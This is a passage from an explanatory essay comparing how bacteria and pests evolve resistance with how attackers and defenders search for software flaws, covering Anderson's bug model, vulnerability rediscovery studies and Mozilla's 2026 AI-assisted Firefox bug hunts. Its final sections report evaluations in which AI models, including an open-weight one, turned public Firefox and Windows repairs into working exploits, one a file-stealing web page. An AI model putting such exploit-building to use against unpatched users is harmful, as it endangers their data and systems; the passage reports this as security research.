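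On other plates, Baym and colleagues put the drug-free region directly next to a very high dose (3,000 times for trimethoprim and 2,000 for ciprofloxacin). A few partly resistant mutants appeared where the drug had diffused over the boundary, but no bacteria spread into the high-dose region. Adding a region with an intermediate dose let them do so, though with more difficulty when the intermediate dose was itself too strong.

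The intermediate region helps so much because it lets resistance evolve one mutation at a time. Suppose that surviving the high dose takes two mutations, each with a rate of 10<sup>−8</sup>. The probability of getting both in a single division is 10<sup>−16</sup>, which is too low for almost any population. But if a cell with one of the mutations has somewhere to grow, it can multiply to 10<sup>8</sup> cells, and by then the other mutation will probably have occurred about once. A weak dose can therefore promote high resistance more than a strong one, because it kills enough ordinary cells to give partly resistant cells an advantage, but leaves the partly resistant cells alive to produce the next mutation.

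### What blindness costs

Selection depends only on how well a variant does now, so it doesn't favor a mutation for being valuable later. Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues (2006), in *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*, measured how much this restricts evolution. They studied an enzyme that lets bacteria break down penicillin-related antibiotics. Five mutations in its gene together increase resistance to the antibiotic cefotaxime about 100,000-fold, and they can occur in 120 different orders (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1).

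Weinreich and colleagues built all 32 possible combinations of the five mutations, put them into *E. coli*, and measured how much cefotaxime each could withstand. In 102 of the 120 possible orders of acquiring the mutations, at least one step fails to increase resistance, so selection would not carry the population past it. The other 18 orders are far from equally likely. Evolution would follow one of only two to four of them half of the time, with the number depending on how strongly selection favours larger improvements.

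Two of the mutations show why their order matters. G238S makes the enzyme better at destroying cefotaxime but less stable, and on its own it raises resistance about 16-fold. M182T makes the enzyme more stable, which helps little when the enzyme is already stable enough, so on its own it does not raise resistance. But after G238S, M182T raises resistance a further 23-fold. An engineer who knew this could introduce the two mutations in either order, but selection favours M182T only once G238S is present.

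The restriction is probably less severe than the figure of 102 out of 120 suggests. Every combination in the experiment had at least one improving step, so no population could get stuck on the way. The count also assumes that a mutation with no immediate benefit never spreads, but such mutations sometimes spread by luck. *Probing Evolutionary Repeatability* (Roy 2009) found that allowing for them opens considerably more paths.

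*A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result from a much larger experiment, which tested more than 260,000 variants of the enzyme that trimethoprim attacks. It found 514 peaks, or variants that no single mutation would improve. In simulations based on these measurements, 75% of the paths reached high resistance (Santa Fe Institute, *Study provides fresh insights into antibiotic resistance, fitness landscapes*, 2023), even though a population that can only climb could get stuck on one of the many low peaks. Papkou and colleagues conclude that a rugged landscape need not prevent adaptation, though it makes the outcome harder to predict. It seems that bacteria can still evolve resistance even though their lack of foresight closes most of the routes to it.

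Evolution's lack of foresight also wastes good variants. On the plates of Baym and colleagues, mutations that increased resistance often slowed growth, and later mutations made up for this. Many of the improved bacteria arose behind the advancing front, where less capable relatives had already used up the food and blocked the way forward. When the researchers moved three of them ahead of the front, all three grew at a dose that stopped the bacteria at the front. A person looking at the whole plate could see where those bacteria would be useful, but the population had no way to move them there.

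An attacker would study a defence and aim for its weak points, but mutations do not concentrate on the drug's target. Several lineages on the trimethoprim plates had a faulty gene for correcting copying errors. These lineages accumulated more than 60 mutations each, compared with fewer than 12 in the others, but reached the highest dose at about the same time. Most of the extra mutations appear to have made no difference to resistance.

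Drug developers can prepare for bacteria to evolve resistance to a new drug, whereas bacteria cannot prepare for a drug they have never encountered. Martins, Judák and colleagues (2025), in *Antibiotic candidates for Gram-positive bacterial infections induce multidrug resistance*, studied how bacteria evolve resistance in the laboratory to antibiotics that have not reached the market. As their title indicates, exposure to such candidates can produce bacteria that resist several drugs at once. This result counts against the candidates, but developers benefit from being able to learn it before the drugs are sold. Laboratory tests are useful for this because a bacterial population will behave in roughly the same way whether or not the drug is ever sold, and it cannot deliberately withhold resistance during testing.

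### Numbers, speed and borrowed genes

Blind search still works because bacteria are so numerous and divide so quickly. A mutation that occurs once in a billion divisions is likely to occur about ten times while one infection grows to 10<sup>10</sup> cells. In good conditions, *E. coli* can divide every half hour, which makes 48 generations in a day. The same number of human generations would take over a thousand years.

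Bacteria can also acquire resistance genes from other bacteria. Many of these genes sit on mobile pieces of DNA that pass from cell to cell, a process called horizontal gene transfer. *Proteomic Insights into Bacterial Responses to Antibiotics*, a review of research on common hospital infections, describes this process as a more important source of resistance than mutation for the bacteria it covers. The genes can cross between species and even genera, so one population can acquire resistance that evolved in another instead of evolving it independently.

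Gene transfer weakens the case for combining drugs, which assumes that resistance to each drug arises independently. Suppose that resistance to each of two drugs arises by mutation once in 10<sup>8</sup> divisions, and that one cell in 10<sup>9</sup> receives a piece of DNA carrying resistance to both. Multiplying the mutation rates gives a 10<sup>−16</sup> chance that a cell becomes resistant to both drugs, but the true chance is about 10<sup>−9</sup>, ten million times higher. A third drug adds no protection if the same piece of DNA also carries resistance to it. Treating patients with any one of the drugs also favours cells that carry resistance to all of them, so resistance to a drug can spread where nobody is using it.

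Gene transfer also removes the need to take one step at a time, since a cell can receive a gene that already has all its useful mutations. The laboratory experiments mostly leave this out. Weinreich and colleagues say they disregarded gene transfer. *Deciphering Common Genetic Pathways to Antibiotic Resistance in Escherichia coli*, which repeated the plate experiment on a smaller scale in 2025, notes the same limitation and adds that gene transfer plays a major part in spreading resistance in hospitals. The experiments are good evidence on how mutation and selection work, but they probably make resistance look harder to acquire than it is in practice. Tuberculosis fits the simple arithmetic better because its bacteria become resistant mainly through their own mutations.

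### Several barriers at once

*The clarifying role of time series data*, a paper on the evolution of HIV, relates the probability of resistance to two quantities. One of them increases with population size and mutation rate, and the other is the advantage *s* that a resistant mutant has over the rest. In the standard theory for a population of steady size, a new mutant with a small advantage has a chance of about 2*s* of escaping early extinction. The number of resistant lineages that become established in each generation is then roughly

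$$N\,m\times 2s$$

Halving any of the three factors halves the result. People have slowed the evolution of resistance by reducing each of them. The largest reductions have come from lowering *m*, because when resistance requires several mutations at once, its probability is the product of several small probabilities.

HIV treatment is the best-known success. *The clarifying role of time series data* reports that a patient's chance of developing drug resistance within a year of treatment fell from over 80% in the early 1990s to under 10% in the early 2010s. *More effective drugs lead to harder selective sweeps* (Feder, Rhee and colleagues, 2016) collected results from published trials of 21 treatments. After a year, zidovudine alone was still suppressing the virus in 5% of patients, while a combination of zidovudine, lamivudine and boosted lopinavir was still suppressing it in 100%.

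In Feder and colleagues' data, effectiveness generally rose gradually and depended on which drugs doctors combined as well as how many. They reject the account, sometimes given, that three drugs succeeded where two had failed. The combination of lamivudine, abacavir and tenofovir, for example, often fails rapidly. All three drugs belong to the same class and block the same viral enzyme in a similar way. The virus may need more mutations to resist better drugs, but these drugs may also shrink the viral population faster or have milder side effects, so that patients miss fewer doses. The data could not separate these explanations.

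Feder and colleagues also looked for signs of rarer resistance in virus samples from 6,717 patients treated between 1989 and 2013. If resistant mutants arise often, several unrelated ones can spread together and keep the population diverse, but if they arise rarely, the descendants of a single mutant replace everything else. In patients on treatments that worked about half the time, viruses with three resistance mutations were about as diverse as viruses with none, but on treatments that worked 80% of the time, they were less than half as diverse. *Correction* (Feder, Rhee and colleagues, 2017) fixed errors affecting 140 of the sequences, which changed the results only slightly.

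The meaning of the pattern is less certain. *On the unfounded enthusiasm for soft selective sweeps II* critically reviews the inference, and *The clarifying role of time series data* offers two hypotheses that could explain the diversity seen under the early drugs, only one of which is frequent mutation. The fall in resistance is a separate finding that holds whichever hypothesis is right.

A single drug can sometimes put up two barriers to resistance. D-cycloserine, a tuberculosis drug, blocks two enzymes that the bacteria need. *Comparative fitness analysis of D-cycloserine resistant mutants* estimates the rate of mutation to resistance at around 10<sup>−11</sup> per division, about 300 times lower than for rifampicin. The rate may be low because the drug has two targets or, as the paper allows, because only a handful of mutations can make the bacteria resistant.

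Drug combinations fail when the bacteria don't face all the drugs in the same place at the same time. Patients may take the drugs irregularly or receive counterfeit ones, and some bacteria live in lung cavities that one drug reaches and another doesn't. Colijn and colleagues call this "functional monotherapy", because the bacteria face only one of the several drugs prescribed. A bacterium with one resistance mutation can then multiply until another mutation arises, much as in the intermediate region of a plate.

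Barriers that look numerous can also share a weakness. Fish farmers vaccinate salmon and trout against a bacterium called *Yersinia ruckeri*, and the vaccine prompts the immune system to attack it in many ways. Kennedy and Read describe how a resistant form evolved separately in four lineages. Each time, a single mutation stopped the bacterium from building its flagella (the filaments it swims with), which was enough to defeat all of these immune responses.

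### Acting while the population is small

Resistance to vaccines is much rarer than resistance to drugs. Most human vaccines have kept working for decades, and smallpox died out without producing a strain that could spread among vaccinated people. Kennedy and Read rule out the explanation that bacteria evolve resistance more readily than viruses, because viruses quickly become resistant to antiviral drugs and several kinds of bacteria have never become resistant to their vaccines. They propose that the difference comes from timing and the number of targets.

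Doctors usually prescribe drugs once a patient has symptoms, when the infection may have grown to billions of cells. A vaccine prepares the immune system in advance, so it acts on the few cells that first enter the body. In rodents, vaccination against tuberculosis reduced the peak number of bacteria by a factor of 100 to 100,000. The expected number of resistant mutants falls in proportion. If vaccination kept a population at 10<sup>6</sup> instead of 10<sup>9</sup>, the expected number of mutations to isoniazid resistance would fall from the 48 in the earlier table to 0.048.

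Early action also makes partial resistance less useful. In a patient who is already infectious, a variant that survives treatment for two extra days has two more days to infect somebody else. If the immune system destroys the infection long before the patient becomes infectious, surviving slightly longer doesn't help the variant spread. Small improvements then cannot accumulate from one patient to the next.

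Vaccines also create many barriers to resistance. Healthy people can have about 100 different antibodies against tetanus toxin after a booster, and the set differs from person to person. A variant that escapes one person's antibodies may therefore fail against the next person's.

The strongest evidence that timing matters comes from zidovudine, an HIV drug that has been used both early and late. HIV regularly becomes resistant to it when infected patients take it alone. But when health workers took it straight after an accidental exposure, it cut their risk of infection fivefold. Kennedy and Read caution that preventive use can backfire if resistant strains are already circulating, because the drug then removes their competitors.

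Vaccines that pathogens have evolved to resist tend to lack one of the two advantages. Vaccines against Marek's disease, a viral disease of chickens, prevented illness but not infection. The virus could still reach large numbers inside vaccinated birds and spread to others, and it overcame two generations of vaccine. The hepatitis B vaccine does prevent infection, but almost all of its protection depends on one site of nine amino acids on the virus, and any of several single mutations there can let the virus escape. Newer whooping cough vaccines have both weaknesses to some degree. They contain fewer of the bacterium's proteins than the old vaccine did, and they may not stop it from spreading. After they were introduced, strains that lack one of those proteins became more common in several countries, especially among vaccinated patients.

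This comparison is across diseases, so other differences between them could contribute. Kennedy and Read acknowledge that researchers may have succeeded in making vaccines only against organisms with little capacity to change. HIV, hepatitis C and malaria vary a great deal and have been notoriously hard to vaccinate against, and influenza changes so fast that its vaccine needs regular updating. The failures fit the explanation well, but there are few of them. Resistance has seldom made a vaccine useless, and vaccination still brought substantial health benefits after resistant strains appeared.

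Population size matters because each division is a chance to mutate, and treatments that shrink a population equally fast can allow different numbers of divisions. If 10 of every 100 bacteria divide and 15 die each hour under one drug, while 1 divides and 6 die under another, both populations shrink by 5% an hour, but the first has ten times as many divisions and so ten times as many chances to mutate. In their model of tuberculosis, Colijn and colleagues found that a drug that kills bacteria carries a higher risk of new resistance than one that slows their division, if the numbers fall at the same rate. A drug that kills fast enough can still be safer, because the population doesn't last long enough to go through many divisions.

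### Making resistance less of an advantage

Resistance also spreads more slowly when some of the population is not exposed to a given treatment. If doctors give different drugs to different patients, resistance to one drug helps a pathogen only in the patients who take that drug. If resistance also slows the pathogen's growth, it is a handicap in all the other patients. Farmers do this more deliberately against insects.

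Since 1996 farmers have planted cotton, maize and other crops with added genes from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) that make the plants poisonous to certain pests. By 2015 these varieties covered more than 80% of the land planted with maize and cotton in the United States. Pests that can survive on them have a very large advantage. To reduce that advantage, farmers plant refuges, areas of ordinary plants where insects without resistance can live and breed.

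*Refuges of conventional host plants counter dominant resistance of cotton bollworm* explains that refuges work especially well when resistance is rare and recessive, meaning an insect needs two copies of the resistance gene to survive on the crop. Survivors from the Bt field then mostly mate with the far more numerous insects from the refuge. Their offspring have only one copy, so the crop kills them.

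A simple calculation shows how much a refuge can slow resistance. Suppose that one gene copy in 1,000 confers resistance, and that an insect needs two copies to survive on the Bt crop. In a population of 10 million insects, about 10 have two copies. If all the insects feed on the crop, only those 10 survive to mate, and the whole next generation is resistant. Now suppose that 5% of the insects grow up in a refuge. About 500,000 survive there, far outnumbering the nine or ten survivors from the Bt crop, and the share of resistance genes rises only from 0.100% to 0.102% in the next generation. In this model, the refuge keeps resistance rare for about fifty generations before it spreads quickly.

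The result depends heavily on the dose of toxin. If insects with one copy of the resistance gene can also survive on the crop, about 19,000 of them join the breeding population, and the share of resistance genes jumps from 0.1% to 1.9% in one generation. The usual strategy therefore combines refuges with a high dose. *Field-Evolved Resistance in Corn Earworm to Cry Proteins* explains that the plants are meant to make enough toxin to kill nearly all insects with one copy. The US Environmental Protection Agency requires a plan for managing resistance before anyone may sell a Bt crop.

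Refuges have delayed resistance, but it has still spread. *Refuges of conventional host plants counter dominant resistance of cotton bollworm* reports that resistance had practical consequences for pest control in 3 cases by 2005 and 26 by 2020. *Fitness Costs and Incomplete Resistance Associated with Delayed Evolution of Practical Resistance* adds that the 26 cases involved 11 pest species and nine toxins in seven countries. The corn earworm is one of the pests that became resistant in the field. The paper also associates fitness costs and incomplete resistance with delayed resistance. A fitness cost means that resistant insects do worse than others on ordinary plants, so the refuge selects against them. Resistance is incomplete when even resistant insects do less well on the Bt crop than on ordinary plants.

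Refuges also require a sacrifice that combination therapy does not. A patient who takes several drugs lowers their own risk of resistance, but a farmer who plants a refuge loses part of a crop to pests while every farmer in the area benefits, so each has a reason to leave the refuge to the neighbours. Newer crops that make two or more toxins can need smaller refuges, because an insect that resists one toxin usually dies from another. Where pests already resist one of a crop's two toxins, however, only the other still protects it.

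## Attackers and defenders searching for the same flaws

Bacteria become resistant by chance, and selection then favours the resistant ones. Someone trying to break into a computer can look for a weakness on purpose, so the computer can become much harder to defend even if the weakness stays the same.

Spectre, a weakness in the design of many modern processors, is an example. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions it will need next and carries them out early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain in its cache, and an attacker can use them to work out secret data. Processors had worked this way for years before researchers published the weakness in January 2018. The chips already in use stayed the same, but many more people started looking for related weaknesses, and some of the ones they found bypassed the first defences.

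Spectre is a vulnerability, a fault that lets someone break a system's security rules. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability.

### A million bugs and one attacker

In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson imagines a large program such as Windows 2000 with a million bugs, each with a mean time between failures of a billion hours. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to get a list of informers from a British Army computer. His day job leaves him only 1,000 hours a year for testing. Brian, whose job is to stop him, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and the help of allied governments, which together give him ten million hours of testing a year.

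With a million bugs, the program fails about once in 1,000 hours, so Paddy finds about one bug a year. Brian finds about 10,000, but that is only 1% of the total, so the chance that he has found Paddy's bug is about 1%. Anderson's text gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, but those figures would take 100 million hours of testing, and even at 10% Brian would probably not know about Paddy's bug.

Brian does badly despite having 10,000 times Paddy's resources, because he needs to find the particular bug that Paddy has found, while Paddy can use any bug. Finding any bug takes about 1,000 hours, but finding a particular one takes a billion hours on average, or a century at Brian's pace. The attacker's advantage therefore equals the number of bugs. After ten years Paddy has found about ten, and Brian probably knows about one of them. Anderson adds that by then Microsoft would be ignoring Brian's reports,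 which would arrive at about 27 a day.

### Three ways out

Anderson considers three ways out of this problem. One is that few of the bugs may affect security. If only 1% do, Paddy needs 100,000 hours to find a useful one, so he would have to recruit about 100 helpers or trade information with other groups. That is still far easier than Brian's task, since Brian needs a billion hours on average to find the same bug.

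One repair may also remove a whole class of bugs. If half the bugs are stack overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a block of temporary memory, a new compiler might eliminate all the overflows. Brian would need 69 years of testing to find that many. But Paddy's search time only doubles, to 2,000 hours per bug, because half a million other bugs remain. Removing a class of bugs helps much more when attackers depend on that class.

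Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes a design change that blocked one way of attacking its browser. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a process with few powers. Security researchers had escaped the sandbox several times by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript code builds its objects. Mozilla froze these prototypes by default instead of repairing each hole separately. When it later used AI models to search for flaws, it found in its logs many attempts to escape this way, which the frozen prototypes had stopped.

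The last solution is to make the security-critical part of the system small enough for defenders to find all its bugs. Suppose that this part is a thousandth of the program and contains a thousandth of the bugs. If both sides test only this part, they find each bug a thousand times sooner, after a million hours of testing on average. If Brian does nothing, Paddy still finds his first bug after about 1,000 hours. But with ten million hours of testing a year, Brian has only a 1 in 22,000 chance of missing any given bug, so he will probably find and fix all 1,000. Paddy's chance of finding any of them before Brian does is about one in ten. Anderson didn't expect companies to build systems this way soon, because a minimal core makes applications harder to write and companies compete to attract developers.

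### Better tools for both sides

Better tools for finding bugs can help attackers as well as defenders. Anderson examined whether publishing a program's source code helps attackers or defenders more. He found that making bugs easier to find helps both equally when a large program's failure rate falls in inverse proportion to testing (the *K*/*t* law).

Suppose defenders have tested a program for 10,000 hours and the next bug now takes about 10,000 hours to find. If everybody had used a tool from the start that made the search ten times faster, the defenders would have done the equivalent of 100,000 ordinary hours of testing. The next bug would then take about 100,000 ordinary hours to find, or 10,000 with the tool, so an attacker would need as long as if nobody had the tool.

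The tool's benefits to attackers and defenders don't cancel if it arrives after the defenders have finished testing. An attacker who gets it then needs only 1,000 hours to find the next bug. The defenders would have to test for another 9,000 hours with it to bring the attacker's time back up to 10,000. If the defenders get the tool first, they can do this testing before any attacker has it.

Anderson's example with Paddy and Brian leads to a similar result over a longer period. Let *N* be the number of bugs, *M* the MTBF of each, and *A* and *D* the hours that the attacker and the defender spend on testing each year. Suppose also that Brian's side repairs each bug as soon as he finds it and that nobody adds new ones. After *t* years, the expected number of unrepaired bugs that Paddy has found is

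$$U(t)=N\,e^{-Dt/M}\left(1-e^{-At/M}\right)$$

The first exponential is the share of bugs that Brian has missed, and the bracket is the share that Paddy has found. A tool that makes both of them 100 times faster has the same effect as multiplying *t* by 100:

| Time with ordinary tools | Time with tools 100 times faster | Unrepaired bugs Paddy has found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 days | 1 |
| 10 years | 5 weeks | 9 |
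| 100 years | 1 year | 37 |
| 500 years | 5 years | 3 |
| 1,000 years | 10 years | 0.05 |

With the faster tools, the peak is still 37 bugs, but it comes after a year instead of a century. Brian also nearly finishes the job within ten years instead of a thousand. Tools that both sides share can therefore make things worse for defenders at first and much better later. If Brian gets the faster tools a year before Paddy, the peak falls to about 14 bugs.

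AI companies have recently given some defenders a head start of this kind. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview to a handful of organisations. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave approved partners first access to GPT-6 Cyber. That model would be useful to an attacker. In OpenAI's tests, it reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and built 948 working exploits that give a program privileges it shouldn't have.

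A head start helps defenders only if they use it. Anderson's team once gave a company nine months to fix a flaw before publishing it, and the company spent the whole time arguing about which department was to blame. Attackers can also concentrate on parts of a program that defenders neglect. For example, volunteers who work on Linux are unlikely to test its smartcard drivers as thoroughly as a hostile government might.

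### How often two people find the same vulnerability

In his example, Anderson assumes that all bugs are equally hard to find and that testers search independently. If some bugs are much easier to find, or if testers use similar methods, defenders will find the attacker's bugs more often. How often separate searchers find the same bug also matters to governments, which must decide whether to report the vulnerabilities they find or keep them for spying. Anderson points out that an American agency that reports a flaw in Windows protects 250 million Americans, but gives up the chance to use it against 500 million Europeans and Japanese.

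Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied one private group's collection of more than 200 exploits for zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws with no publicly released fix. The collection covered 2002 to 2016. Outsiders found and disclosed a median of 5.76% of these vulnerabilities in a year and 0.87% in 90 days. Over the full 14 years, the figure was 40%. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average, although a quarter lasted less than about 18 months. Building one took a median of 22 days, which is short compared with how long most of them lasted.

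*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined over 2,600 vulnerabilities, most rated high or critical in severity, in four widely used programs and found more overlap. It counted a vulnerability as rediscovered if at least two parties reported it before it became public.

| Program | Share rediscovered |
|---|---|
| Android | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 14% |
| Chrome | 10.8% |
| OpenSSL | 3.4% |
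| All four | 12.7% |

The first version of the paper gave figures about three percentage points higher for Chrome and Firefox. Herr and colleagues lowered them after removing duplicate reports from Google's own testing software and repeat reports from the same person. OpenSSL's figure rests on only two rediscoveries among 57 vulnerabilities. For Android and Chrome, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the original report.

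The two studies probably differ because they looked at different kinds of searchers. People who report flaws to Google or Mozilla often use the same tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unexpected inputs until it crashes. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private groups look for different flaws and use different techniques, including manual analysis. Their data also come from a single group. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that the data measure how often a vulnerability became public, which isn't quite what critics of government secrecy worry about. A second attacker who found the same flaw and kept quiet would not appear in the data.

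Even so, both studies give rates well above the 1% in Anderson's example, so repairing the flaws defenders happen to find disarms attackers more often than his example suggests. But attackers still keep most of their vulnerabilities. At 5.76% a year, an attacker with ten would lose about one every two years.

### Whether old code runs out of vulnerabilities

Rediscovery rates also give a rough idea of what share of vulnerabilities remains undiscovered. If searchers worked independently and all flaws were equally hard to find, the chance that someone else had found a given flaw would equal the share of all flaws that others had found. A rate of 12.7% would then mean that about seven in eight flaws were still undiscovered. In practice, people tend to find the same easy flaws, so the undiscovered share could be even larger.

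Repairs do little to protect anyone if the supply of vulnerabilities is practically endless. According to Herr and colleagues, Rescorla argued in 2005 that finding and repairing vulnerabilities had little long-term benefit. Ozment responded the same year with evidence that different people sometimes find the same vulnerability. Microsoft credited more than one finder in just under 8% of cases in its security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. Ozment also used models of software reliability to estimate the total number of vulnerabilities in the operating system BSD. In 2006, Ozment and Schechter found that reports of vulnerabilities in the oldest code of OpenBSD, a related system, were slowly becoming rarer.

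But a falling number of reports may mean either that the code has few vulnerabilities left or that searchers have found most of what their methods can find. Firefox is an example of the second. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* says that after decades of fuzzing and regular security review, an AI model found many more bugs in the browser, including kinds of logic error that fuzzers had missed. Mozilla later found a 15-year-old bug in how Firefox handles captions on web forms and a 20-year-old one in its code for converting XML documents.

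### Firefox in 2026

Mozilla fixed a fairly steady number of security bugs each month until the end of January 2026. According to figures copied from Mozilla's chart in a blog post (Willison, 2026), it fixed between 17 and 31 a month in 2025, with an average of 21.5. It fixed 25 in January 2026, 61 in February, 76 in March and 423 in April.

One search with Claude Mythos Preview found most of the bugs that Mozilla repaired in April, 271 of them. Mozilla's staff found another 111, about a third with the same model, a third with other models and a third by methods such as fuzzing. Outsiders reported the remaining 41, which is nearly twice as many as Mozilla used to repair in a month from all sources. Mozilla says that other projects have also seen a marked increase in outside reports. Finding bugs seems to have become easier for many people at once, as one would expect from the symmetry argument.

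Not every bug on the list would let an attacker take over a computer. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It bases a high rating on the type of crash and does not build an exploit to check whether the bug can be exploited. Attackers also usually have to combine several flaws to get through the browser's layers of defence.

Unlike an extra drug in a combination, an extra layer adds to the attacker's search time instead of multiplying it. Bacteria seldom keep a mutation that brings no immediate benefit, but an attacker can find one flaw, keep it for years and then look for the next. Layers still help because all the flaws have to remain unrepaired until the attack. If an attack needs three flaws and each has an 80% chance of lasting that long, the attack has a 51% chance of working.

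### Can defenders find them all?

In April 2026, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* declared that "the defects are finite" and that defenders were entering a world where they could finally find them all. It argues that attackers have traditionally had an advantage because machines could find only some kinds of bugs. An attacker could spend months of skilled human effort finding one of the others, but defenders couldn't search a whole browser that carefully. If AI makes every kind of bug easy to find, this advantage shrinks. Mozilla reports that it has found no category or complexity of vulnerability that people can find and Mythos Preview can't.

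Code that nobody changes has a finite number of defects. Whether defenders can find them all depends on how hard the hardest ones are to find. In the example with Paddy and Brian, every bug is equally hard to find, so a tool 100 times faster makes it feasible to find them all. Under the *K*/*t* law, bugs range from easy to extremely hard to find, and each tenfold increase in testing removes only about as many as the last one. A tool 100 times faster would then remove two more batches and leave the harder bugs in place.

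Mozilla believes the range has an end. It has seen no bug in these searches that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, and it argues that people can understand Firefox because they designed it in separate modules. This is some evidence against a long tail of incomprehensible flaws. But a bug can look easy to find once somebody has explained it, and Mozilla can't assess the bugs the searches missed. Mozilla also acknowledges that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand. Bugs might then grow more complicated as fast as the tools for finding them improve.

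Later searches kept finding serious bugs. Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026), published on 13 October, lists at least six high-impact flaws that a researcher at OpenAI reported. By November, OpenAI said GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously undisclosed vulnerabilities in Firefox, which Mozilla rated high severity. According to TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026), Firefox 159, released in late October, contained 167 security fixes.

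These numbers are hard to compare over time because they depend on reporting rules. A CVE is an entry in a public list of vulnerabilities. Mozilla used to group many internally found bugs under one entry, and it listed the 316 fixed in Firefox 150 under three. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, explain that Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each bug. Under this rule, the same 316 bugs would produce more than a hundred times as many entries. They warn that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security, partly because companies don't have to list bugs they find themselves. Firefox also moved to a faster release cycle in September 2026, so fixes per release are not comparable with fixes per month.

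The autumn results show that the April search missed many serious bugs or that new ones arrived soon afterwards. Mozilla said in May that it was pleased with its progress but had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden bugs. Some of the later finds may be old bugs, since a second tester often finds bugs that the first one missed, and others may come from new code. To tell the old from the new, researchers would need to know when each bug entered the code and how much searching it took to find.

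If most bugs come from new code, searching the existing code will never eliminate them all. The number of bugs will settle at the level where they are fixed as fast as new ones appear, as in the model with a steady rate *b* of new faults. Better tools can lower that level, but it would reach zero only if new bugs stopped appearing. Mozilla planned to have AI models check each change as programmers add it to the code, which could stop many bugs before they reach users.

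Finding bugs also creates work for the people who repair them. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reports that when the first hundred or so AI-found bugs arrived in February 2026, Mozilla brought in several engineering teams and treated them as an emergency. More than 100 people contributed code to the larger effort that followed. *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026) reports that by November the Firefox team was spending 27% of its engineering effort on security repairs, up from about 10% a year earlier. If the total effort stayed the same, the team had about a fifth less time for everything else.

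Ajit Varma, the head of Firefox, is fairly optimistic and thinks AI lets engineers repair weaknesses before criminals use them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned that the flood of AI-found vulnerabilities could cause more outages if companies handle it badly. Both could be right, because a hurried repair can close a security hole and still break something else.

Mozilla can move engineers to this work, but many open-source projects have only small teams. Some products have nobody left to write repairs, and Ablon and Bogart call the vulnerabilities in them "immortal". A better search tool gives attackers more flaws to exploit in an abandoned product, and its owners can protect themselves only by isolating or replacing it.

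## What a published repair tells attackers

Attackers can often work out what was wrong with a program by comparing it before and after a security repair, then attack people who still use the old version. By contrast, nobody could use Intel's correction of the Pentium to make the older chips divide worse, and bacteria gain nothing from the announcement of a new drug.

### Who learns what, and when

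A flaw that defenders find first usually goes through these steps:

| Step | What defenders learn | What attackers can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody finds the flaw | Only the finder knows about it | Nothing, unless they find it too |
| The finder reports it privately | The program's maker learns of it | Perhaps a rumour that a flaw exists |
| The maker writes a repair | What caused the flaw | Nothing, if the work stays private |
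| The repair becomes public | Users learn that they should update | What changed, and so where older copies are weak |
| Users install the repair | Whether it works or breaks something else | Which systems still lack it |
| Attackers use the flaw | That attacks are happening, if anyone notices | Which attacks succeed |

The patch gap is the time between a repair becoming public and its reaching users. For open-source programs, it can begin before users have anything to install. Mozilla, for example, puts security repairs into Firefox's public code before it ships the version that contains them. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), Mozilla describes these repairs in the public code as ordinary improvements and gives no details of the flaw. When a company keeps its code private, attackers usually see the repair only when customers do, so the gap is the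 time customers take to install it.

Publication also gives attackers who already knew about the flaw a reason to use it at once, because they learn that it will soon be worthless.

### What AI models can do with a repair

Turning a repair into an exploit used to take scarce expertise. Anthropic tested its restricted model Claude Mythos Preview on 18 recent Firefox repairs, and it built working exploits for eight of the flaws. It also built eight exploits from 21 repairs to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours not weeks to build exploits* adds that the first Firefox exploit was ready within an hour of the repair becoming public, 18 days before Mozilla shipped the repaired version.

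*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports a similar experiment by the research organisation Epoch AI. The researchers used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, and its developer cannot recall or update every copy. For each version of Firefox, the researchers gave the model some simple tools and only the information that was public when that version came out. They told it to look for repairs that had not yet reached users and gave it no further help. The goal was a web page that could steal a file from the computer of anyone who opened it.

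The model succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours, and the fastest attempt took 12.

An attacker starting from nothing would probably have spent more than $1,000, because Epoch spent over $100,000 on its Firefox research, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. A published repair was not always enough by itself, since the attacks on the most recent versions needed a second, unpublished flaw to get past Firefox's other protections. Epoch reported the flaw to Mozilla, which repaired it in Firefox 159. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome browser failed after about $100,000 of computing, but Ament and colleagues do not take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe from better prompts or stronger models.

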